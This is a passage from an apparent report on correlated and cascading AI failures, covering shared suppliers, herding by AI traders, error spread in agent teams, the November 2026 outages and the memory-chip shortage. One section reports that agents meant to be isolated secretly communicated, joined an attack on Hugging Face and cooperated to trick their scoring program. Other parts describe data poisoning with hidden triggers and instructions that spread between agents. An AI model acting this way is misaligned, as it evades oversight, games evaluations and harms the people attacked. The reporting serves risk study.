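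*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more likely. Some of the excluded applicants may also have been unsuitable. When Kim and colleagues changed the simulation so that firms had to fill their jobs, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

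### Models, clouds, chips and data

Two AI vendors may depend on the same supplier, just as two paint makers may depend on one pigment plant, so a company that buys from both vendors may still depend on that one supplier. AI systems can share a model, the cloud service and chips that run it, or its training data, and each kind of sharing leads to a different kind of failure.

When many products use the same model, its defects appear in all of them, and an update can change them all at once. Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part and few refused. But those agents also communicated, so their similarity was only part of the cause.

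Cloud failures are easier to notice because the systems stop responding. Two vendors with different models can go down together if both rent servers in the same cloud region. In a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

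Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. If its factories stopped, most AI services could run for months on the chips already in data centers, but they could hardly grow.

Failures from shared training data are the hardest to detect, because every system keeps running without reporting a fault. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger they tested only made the model produce gibberish. But if such documents were on the public web, several companies could collect them without sharing a supplier. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count data, software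 libraries and update channels as part of the AI supply chain, along with hardware and cloud providers.

A report that the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published on 23 November 2026 distinguishes two risks. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report uses "concentration risk" for dependence on a common provider and "correlation risk" for systems that respond or fail alike even without one. Counting vendors doesn't reveal either risk. Shared failures also threaten insurers, which rely on their customers not all making claims at once. The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives, and does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is useful for deciding what to check, but the measurements of shared errors are stronger evidence that the problem exists.

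*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) likewise distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the joint failure of several. Its example of joint failure is a market in which firms with similar models all sell at once.

### Would AI traders follow the herd?

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the largest economies, warned that trading could become more correlated if firms use the same AI models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that firms might take similar positions and then react to stress in the same way, which would amplify the shock.

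Later that year, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve published an experiment that seems to contradict these warnings. They had language models repeat a trading game that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. In the game's simplest form, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and the price starts at 50. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

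After one purchase, the price rises to 70. A second trader with a good hint should value the asset at about 84 and buy, and one with a bad hint should value it at 50 and sell. Traders who follow the crowd against their own hint lose money on average, but people sometimes do it anyway. The language models followed the crowd less often than the professionals did and relied mainly on their own hints. But they herded when Hansen and Lee told them to maximize profit in a version of the game where imitation is profitable.

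This is good evidence that AI traders would not simply copy each other. But the authorities worry mostly about a common cause, which the game largely rules out by giving each trader a separate hint. In a real market, thousands of traders might ask the same model about the same news. Each would then follow its own analysis, as the models did in the experiment, and all would reach the same conclusion.

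Another 2025 experiment, by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In a game where human traders regularly create price bubbles, language models traded at prices close to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. Such a market could be calmer on most days but still react badly to something every model misjudges. Similar strategies have also caused trouble without AI. In August 2007, several computer-driven hedge funds with similar holdings lost heavily within days, apparently because forced sales by one fund pushed down the prices of what the others held.

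Traders can avoid herding if they notice that others are making the same choice and choose differently. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which people varied their choices when the game rewarded them for it, but language models' choices remained as similar as before. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, AI shippers began by making nearly the same choices. Prices and capacity responded to those choices, so whether the shippers kept choosing alike depended on the market's rules. Regulators may therefore be able to limit herding through market design, even if the models remain alike.

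### What diversity costs and when it helps

Using different models to avoid shared failures may mean using worse ones. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Each extra vendor also adds contracts, security reviews and testing.

Using a checker from a different model family can still be worth some loss of accuracy. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and a second model checks it. With those correlations, a checker from the same family that is also wrong 5% of the time would share the first model's mistake on 2.8% of all questions, while an equally accurate checker from another family would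 do so on 1.9%. If the checker from another family were wrong 10% of the time, it would share the mistake on 2.7% of questions, still slightly less often than the same-family checker, but it would raise more false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

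Part of the reason is that these models made many mistakes. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering their error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. When errors are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation, so diversity matters most for systems that are already accurate.

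Tieman and Markou suggest choosing models by how differently they write rather than by who made them. They measured similarity between 38 models' responses to everyday prompts by testing how much better two responses compress together than separately, a method that needs no answer key. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, a modest gain.

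A check that doesn't use a language model can be less likely to miss the same errors that models miss. For example, running a program against tests can expose a bug that every model has overlooked, provided the model that wrote the program didn't also write the tests.

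## Do errors spread from one AI agent to another?

Two AI models that never communicate can make the same mistake because they are alike. In a team of AI agents, one agent's mistake can also cause the next agent to make a mistake, so errors can cascade.

Agents in a team mostly pass work to each other as text. To produce a report on a company's finances, one agent might split up the job, a second look up the accounts, a third do the calculations and a fourth check the draft. Each agent sees only its own instructions, the messages it receives and whatever its tools return. If the team is a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a hierarchy, a coordinator assigns tasks and collects the results, and in a flat team, the agents message each other directly.

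### How a fault gets from one agent to the next

In the simplest case, one agent produces a wrong result and another accepts it. For example, one agent may copy revenue from the wrong year, and another may use that figure to calculate a growth rate without making any mistake of its own. A checker that reviews only the arithmetic will approve the report.

Faults can also spread through shared memory, such as a file of notes, or a shared tool, such as a database. An agent that writes a wrong figure into the notes can mislead every agent that reads them later, even those working on another task. If the figure was already wrong when the team started, the result is a common-cause failure, not a cascade.

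Finally, agents can copy instructions from each other, since language models don't always distinguish the instructions in a message from the facts. A message that includes an instruction to pass it on can spread like an epidemic. The outbreak grows if the propagation rate, the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects, is above one. Suppose each affected agent writes to five others. If 10% comply, the rate is 0.5 and the outbreak soon ends. If 30% comply, the rate is 1.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent affects about 58 more in the tenth round alone. A filter that stops half of the messages would lower that rate to 0.75.

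### How far one error travels

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one error in teams built with six popular agent frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, the notice eventually affected every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

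In hierarchies, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator affected 100% of the team. An error that began with a worker affected 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it had to get past the coordinator before other workers could see it.

Xie and colleagues also fitted an epidemic model to their results. In this model, β is the chance that an affected agent persuades an agent that reads its output in a given round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops the error. A small error grows if

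β × ρ > δ

where ρ depends on who reads whose messages. If everyone reads everyone else's, ρ is the number of agents minus one. For flat teams, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a flat team of four, an affected agent would therefore persuade about 1.1 others in the first round, while having only one chance in 40 of dropping the error itself. A one-way chain looks safe by this test, because ρ is zero when no message ever comes back. But an error can still travel the whole length of the chain.

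These results probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes. An agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions, and later agents may have had no way to find out that the notice was outdated. The count also measures how many agents accepted the notice, not how many tasks went wrong.

### What one faulty agent costs

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how one faulty agent affects a team's finished work. The researchers took six existing agent teams and made one member of each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages. The teams wrote programs, solved math problems, translated sentences and judged texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. Programming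 scores fell most, by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation, where a single error is less likely to ruin the whole result.

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the same answer. In one hierarchy, two agents debated and a third judged them, so it could notice when one was wrong. An agent in a chain usually has nothing to compare its input with. Faults did more damage in agents that assigned work than in agents that carried it out, by four to five points in two programming teams. Xie and colleagues similarly found that errors spread furthest when they started with the coordinator.

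A newer experiment compares an error that has to spread with one that reaches every agent at once. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave false information either to one agent or to the whole team through its shared input. They tested six team structures and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the false information, and by 16 to 27 points when the whole team did. In one flat team, the shared false information cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

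This is probably because, when only one agent has the false information, the others still have good information and can correct or outvote it. The common-cause failure did several times as much damage as the cascade, so a company that checks the messages between its agents but not the documents they all read may be guarding against the smaller risk.

### Do independent teams multiply errors by 17?

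*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using the same computing budget for each. The six tests included financial analysis, web searches and software repair. The study reported that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centrally coordinated teams.

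These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, as estimated from the text the agents produced, not the number of wrong answers. A single agent failed 53% of the tasks on average, so a team could not fail 17 times as many. Independent teams failed 63% and centrally coordinated ones 54%. When Kim and colleagues compared failed tasks instead, they put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figures did little to explain which teams performed well once the analysis accounted for other properties, such as efficiency.

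The independent agents never exchanged messages, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. Their errors therefore reached the final result unchecked, but no agent's error caused another's. This means the figure of 17.2 is not the rate at which errors spread from one agent to another.

Teams of AI agents made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents when a coordinator reviewed the work or the agents debated it, but 4.6% more when the agents worked independently. Checking took effort that the agents could have spent on the task. Centrally coordinated teams needed about 28 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, and on average completed no more tasks. They scored 81% higher than single agents in financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time, but 50% lower in a planning game where each step depends on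 the one before.

### When messages get lost

A hierarchy may cope badly with missing messages even if it copes well with false ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials, most of them with lost, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks despite these faults, but chains completed only 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

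Nearly all of the difference came from the last handoff, in which one agent sends its evidence to another that checks it or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than chains or hierarchies. For faults in earlier messages, the difference was less than one point. Only flat teams had a second route for the evidence to reach the deciding agent.

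This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who ranked hierarchies first. But their hierarchies gave the top agent several versions of an answer, while those in the later study gave it only one route to the evidence. In both experiments, teams coped best when the deciding agent had a second source, and this mattered more than what the structure was called. Korkali and colleagues found something similar in power grids, where connections can spread damage but can also carry the information that stops a cascade.

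Some of these failures are also hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Unlike a disconnected power line, which stops carrying current, an agent that receives half the evidence can still write a fluent answer.

### Agents that correct each other

Unlike a power line in a cascading blackout, an AI agent can correct errors in the work it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later agents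 removed some true statements as well.

Huang and colleagues tested two checks, telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector to review all messages. In one three-agent programming chain, a faulty agent had cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two checks together brought it back to 75.0%. Planted errors sometimes improved the result, because when an agent noticed one and asked for a correction, the revision could also fix an older mistake that all the agents had missed.

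*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) likewise reports that groups of language-model agents coped better with faulty members than groups of traditional software agents did.

Checking can also make things worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose members criticized each other's views until they suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. In Huang and colleagues' programming tests, a comment that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept code that still contained it.

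A check's success probably depends on what the checker can consult besides the message. A reviewer can test a program or reread the original question, but the reviewers in the experiment by Xie and colleagues may have had no way to verify that the data source had moved.

### Why teams fail when nobody plants an error

Planting errors shows how a team of agents reacts to a fault. To learn which faults are common, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of agent teams at work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted 1,642 records from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups: poor design of the team, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

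*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three groups of failures as 42%, 37% and 21%, based on an earlier set of just over 200 records. The largest group includes unclear instructions and agents that lose track of the conversation or repeat steps. Passing an error between agents is therefore only one of several ways a team can fail, and inspecting messages would not address many of the others.

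According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly designed organization. Leveson similarly argues that reliable parts can make up an unsafe system. But the records Cemri's team used come from agent teams with a shared coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes other failures that arise only when agents work for different people and keep information from each other, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would.

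### Do the results hold for stronger models?

The exact figures are probably out of date. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Stronger agents should make fewer mistakes and catch more of the mistakes other agents pass to them.

Two of the 2026 experiments suggest that the structure of a team will still matter. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every set-up, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when false information reached all the agents. Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a flat team fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. A very capable model can't use evidence it never receives, although it may be better at noticing that something is missing and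 asking for it.

Stronger models may also make some teams of agents unnecessary. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Giving the whole job to one agent prevents errors from spreading through handoffs, but it also means no other agent checks the work.

### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In all these experiments, researchers assume they know which agents can communicate. The same assumption proved wrong in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the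 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone.

Many of the agents were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work, and communication let them cooperate on it. This differs from a simple error cascade, in which one wrong result passes from one agent to the next.

The incident shows that anyone who relies on agents being independent, for example by having one agent review another's work, has to test whether they are. If one agent can recruit another, the rate at which single agents misbehave is a poor guide to how often hundreds will misbehave together. One incident can't show how often isolation fails, but this one shows that an unnoticed connection can involve hundreds of agents.

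### Measuring a propagation rate

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, compare agent systems with power grids and call for maps of how their parts depend on each other, from the hardware up to the agents, but they offer no measurements. Xie and colleagues estimated rates of spread, but only for teams of agents in a laboratory. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to a planted error and used this to predict the effect on the whole team. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. None of these studies gives a propagation rate for agents that companies use day to day.

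The propagation rate would be simple to calculate. If an auditor found 200 errors in the work of a company's agents and traced 60 of them to earlier errors by other agents, the rate would be 60/200 = 0.3.

Collecting the data would be much harder. The auditor would need to know what each agent read and wrote, in what order, and what the right answer was. The sample would have to include tasks that seemed to go well, because some failures go unnoticed and some errors are corrected by another agent. An audit of known failures alone would miss the corrected errors and make the rate look too high.

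The auditor would also have to distinguish cascades from common causes. Two similar models can make the same mistake independently, and in a log it would look as if the second had copied the first. Dobson and colleagues had the same problem with power lines that failed during storms. With agents, unlike with a power grid, a researcher can correct the first agent's error and rerun the second several times, because its answers vary. If the second agent keeps making the same mistake, the first was probably not the cause.

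Tracing what passed between agents is slow, even with good access. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but a small part of the communication was missing. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

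## Has AI already caused cascading failures in the wider world?

Laboratory experiments can show an error passing from one AI agent to another, but not whether AI has disrupted banks, airlines or factories. AI may have caused two recent disruptions, a wave of American computer outages in November 2026 and a shortage of memory chips that began in 2025. No AI system is known to have broken down in either case. If AI caused the damage, it did so by increasing the demand on other people's systems.

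### Six days in November

The outages began on Thursday, 12 November, when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers. The failure lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The air traffic halt followed on Friday. On Monday, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for more than 90 minutes. United's fault affected messages to pilots and calculations of aircraft weight, according to Ryan (2026), in *United Airlines System Outage Delays Flights Nationwide*. On Tuesday, an internal update knocked out several Apple services. The National Security Agency (NSA) also lost a network its staff use for classified information, as Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*.

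Microsoft has explained its failure in the most detail. In July it updated the gateway servers that carry traffic into its network, and the update contained a flaw that could freeze a server under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that load tests missed the flaw because they focused on weaker machines, while newer ones with more processor cores were affected most. The flaw caused no trouble for more than three months. Then Teams traffic moved to the gateways that also handle email, at the busiest time of the North American day, while nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was out of service. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the servers would normally have coped with these conditions combined.

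With 14% of capacity missing, the load on each remaining server rises by about 16% (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). When a server froze, its traffic moved to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and those that engineers brought back failed again under the waiting traffic. This was a cascade much like the ones Motter and Lai modeled, and also a metastable failure like the one at AWS a year earlier.

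JPMorgan's trouble spread much less. The bank blamed a software bug in its own hardware and said other banks were affected only when they dealt with Chase. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services kept working. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, however, lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. If Bussewitz and Sweet are right, the failure disrupted other banks' dealings with Chase but spread no further.

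### From a discovered flaw to a broken system

Many security experts suspect that AI contributed to the outages indirectly, through a chain of four steps.

1. AI models find security flaws faster than people can. Forlini writes that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.
2. Software makers then issue more patches, which are updates that close such flaws. Microsoft fixed at least 570 in its July release, almost three times June's record, and credited AI-aided discovery, as Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, reports. In October it fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.
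3. Attackers may have similar AI tools, so companies hurry. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive whom The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes, says that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.
4. These patches change components that many other programs rely on, so a bad one can stop services that had no flaw themselves.

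The number of patches alone could make a large difference. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 Microsoft fixes in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, which implies about 60 then. Suppose that one fix in 1,000 causes a serious outage somewhere. With 60 fixes, the chance of at least one outage is about 6%, and with 1,200 it is 70%. If hurried testing doubles the failure rate, it rises to 91%. (Real fixes come in bundles, so they don't fail independently, and nobody has published the true rate.)

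Some of the hurry to patch may be unnecessary. Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, but the security firm VulnCheck knew of attackers using only 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. However, defenders have to choose which flaws to fix before they know which ones attackers will use. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

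### How good is the evidence for the patching explanation?

The most direct evidence is a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the bank and NSA outages. The newspaper cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages to botched patches. This may not be independent confirmation, because Warner's office could have heard the same briefings.

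Officials' public statements are compatible with this account but don't confirm it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that these were separate outages linked to "maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages had different causes, but also that patching sometimes causes short-term disruption. Two banks can have separate outages because each installed a bad patch under the same pressure. But the NSA described its own work as scheduled and routine, which doesn't sound like an emergency patch.

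The explanation fits the two best-documented cases poorly. The FAA's contractor was installing a router as part of a modernization program, not closing a security hole. Microsoft's flaw dates from the month of a record patch release, but the company says the defect was specific to a setup that its email service used and did not exist in standard Windows. The defect also lay dormant for months, whereas a rushed patch would be more likely to fail at once. Microsoft has said that "AI tooling" did not cause the outage, but that leaves open why engineers made the July change.

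Little has come out since to settle the matter. Microsoft's final report and the FAA's testimony added details about their own cases. Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account of the outages as a group (*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026). Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News on 24 November that "no one has fully explained anything" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

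### Cascade, shared cause, coincidence or attention?

A single cascade through all six organizations is the least likely explanation. Nobody has identified a path from Microsoft's gateways to the FAA's copper lines, or from either to JPMorgan. Failures cascaded inside both Microsoft and the FAA and spread to their customers, but the two cascades seem to have been separate.

A shared cause is more plausible. Microsoft, the FAA, the NSA and Apple all connected their failures to an update, an installation or maintenance. But outages often start this way. Google's engineers wrote in 2016 that changes to running systems caused roughly 70% of outages. If that rate applied here, there would be a 74% chance that at least four of any six outages involved a change. Evidence that the changes were hurried responses to flaws found by AI would set these outages apart, but so far it exists only for the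 banks and the NSA, and it comes from people speaking anonymously or second-hand.

Whether six outages in six days could be a coincidence depends on what counts as an outage. A 90-minute delay at one airline is much more ordinary than the air traffic halt. If failures strike independently and one large enough for the list happens every two weeks on average, six in six days would occur less than once in 1,000 years. If one happens every two days on average, it would occur about five times a year.

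Press attention can make a list like this longer. After the ground stop, editors had reason to give national coverage to faults they would normally have left to the business pages. This could explain why United's delay and Apple's outage are on the list, but it can't explain the first two failures, which were enormous and happened before anyone was looking for a wave of failures.

These explanations can all be partly true. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect a mixture of old equipment, rushed patches and attacks, although officials have found no sign of an attack in these cases. On present evidence, the most likely explanation is a few unrelated large failures, perhaps one or two patching accidents, and journalists who had started keeping count of such failures.

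Investigators could learn much more from records that the organizations already keep. Change logs would show what each organization installed before its outage, which flaw the change was meant to fix, whether AI had found that flaw, and how long testing took compared with earlier changes. Investigators would also need logs from similar organizations that had no outage. If those organizations had installed just as many rushed patches, the patches would be much less likely to be the cause. To test for coincidence and press attention, investigators could compare automatic measurements of service failures with those from the same weeks in earlier years, since monitoring programs record outages whether or not the press reports them.

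Officials may already be collecting some of this information. According to The Straits Times, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, has asked lenders about the outages. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government created to examine serious incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Even before that, it could not compel anyone to testify and had never reviewed an accidental outage. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a bill to create a new board with subpoena power, and two House members have introduced a separate bill. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027.

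### How AI made ordinary memory scarce

The second case developed over months. Nearly every phone, laptop and car contains DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a processor is working on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's supply. They also make high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that supplies data to AI processors, and making more of one product leaves less factory space for the other.

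Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage. The research firm TrendForce forecast in 2024 that it would exceed 10% of all DRAM output, measured in storage, in 2025. At exactly 10%, its share of the silicon would be

(3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 25%

AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Once the factories were at full capacity, making more chips for data centers left fewer for other buyers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

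The effects soon reached other products. In February 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90% to 95% in a single quarter. Raspberry Pi's largest hobby computer cost $120 until December and reached $205 in February, an increase the company blamed on AI's demand for memory. The research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 12.9% in 2026 and that the average phone would cost 14% more. Buyers probably made the shortage worse by ordering early, as in the bullwhip effect. Lenovo, the largest PC maker, said in November 2025 that it was holding about 50% more parts than usual.

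### How much of the shortage did AI cause?

AI was not the only cause. Memory makers had lost a lot of money during a glut in 2022 and 2023 and had cut output and investment, which left them with little spare capacity. They were also phasing out an older type of DRAM that many cheap devices still used. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which led some people to replace their computers.

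The timing still suggests that AI was the main cause of the price rise. Contract prices were falling at the start of 2025, well after the production cuts, and rose fastest from autumn, when AI companies were placing very large orders. In October, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, which press reports put at up to 40% of world output. This was a target rather than a purchase, but it gave other buyers a reason to secure their own supplies.

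It is hard to say what percentage of the price increase AI caused, because doubling a shortage can more than double its effect on the price. A phone can't work without memory, so manufacturers keep buying even when the price rises steeply. Suppose a 1% price increase reduces their purchases by only 0.2%. If the supply is 10% less than they want to buy at the old price, the price has to rise by about 69% (0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69). With a 5% shortfall, it would rise by only 29%. If AI and the earlier production cuts had each caused half of the shortage, removing either one would have prevented more than half of the price increase, so their shares would add up to more than 100%. It is fair to say that prices would have risen far less without AI, even though AI did not cause the whole shortage.

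The memory shortage is therefore better evidence than the November outages that AI has caused harm to spread from one industry to others. Each step of the shortage is visible in orders, factory plans or prices, and companies along the chain named AI as the reason. The large number of patches and the failures in November are both well documented, but records connecting the two are missing.

But the shortage is a cascade only in a loose sense. It spread from supplier to customer, as a ripple effect does, but it didn't start with a factory breaking down. The memory makers were running at full capacity and selling to the highest bidder. Microsoft's outage was a cascading failure in the strict sense, but nothing published so far shows that AI caused it.

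## Which methods from these fields work for AI?

Engineers, regulators and emergency planners have methods for preventing cascading failures or limiting the damage, and some have begun to try them on AI. Hazard analysis, stress tests, incident reporting, automatic halts and emergency exercises are worth a close look.

### Hazard analysis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for searching a design for hazards, based on Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. Its four steps can be applied, for example, to an AI agent that can change the chlorine dose at a town's water utility.

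1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One loss is that people fall ill, and one hazard is water with too much or too little chlorine.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Operators supervise the agent, the agent sets the dosing pump, and a sensor reports the chlorine level to the agent. The company that updates the agent's model belongs in the diagram too.
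3. They ask how each action could be unsafe. The agent might fail to raise the dose when it should, raise it when it shouldn't, raise it at the wrong moment, or go on raising it for too long.
4. They work out why each of these could happen.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 0.3 milligrams per liter while the agent is aiming for 0.5. The agent adds 0.1 every ten minutes, as designed, and after a little over six hours the true level passes 4, the US limit for the yearly average. The utility needs a second sensor, a maximum dose that the agent can't change, and an alert that reaches the operators, because better software in the agent would not help.

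Google had a similar failure in 2021, which its engineers describe in an article for USENIX, a computer systems research association. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service, so it scheduled a cut to that service's quota. The cut was set for several weeks later to give people time to stop it, but nobody received a notice, and the cut caused a major outage.

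Google's engineers say they have since used STPA to find hundreds of possible failures before they happened, and that each analysis took some weeks of work. But they are promoting the method, and they have had trouble spreading it even inside the company. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most people who took a three-day workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

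More independent tests had mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyze train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students found more safety requirements with STPA than with two older methods, but STPA took longer. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. STPA found all 40 equipment failures listed in the plant's existing analysis and described human errors in more detail, but Koivisto saw little benefit for the extra time. STPA also did not rank the many scenarios it produced.

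A longer list of hazards does not prove that a method prevents accidents. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that one way to check would be to compare the list with what goes wrong over a system's lifetime, but this would take years.

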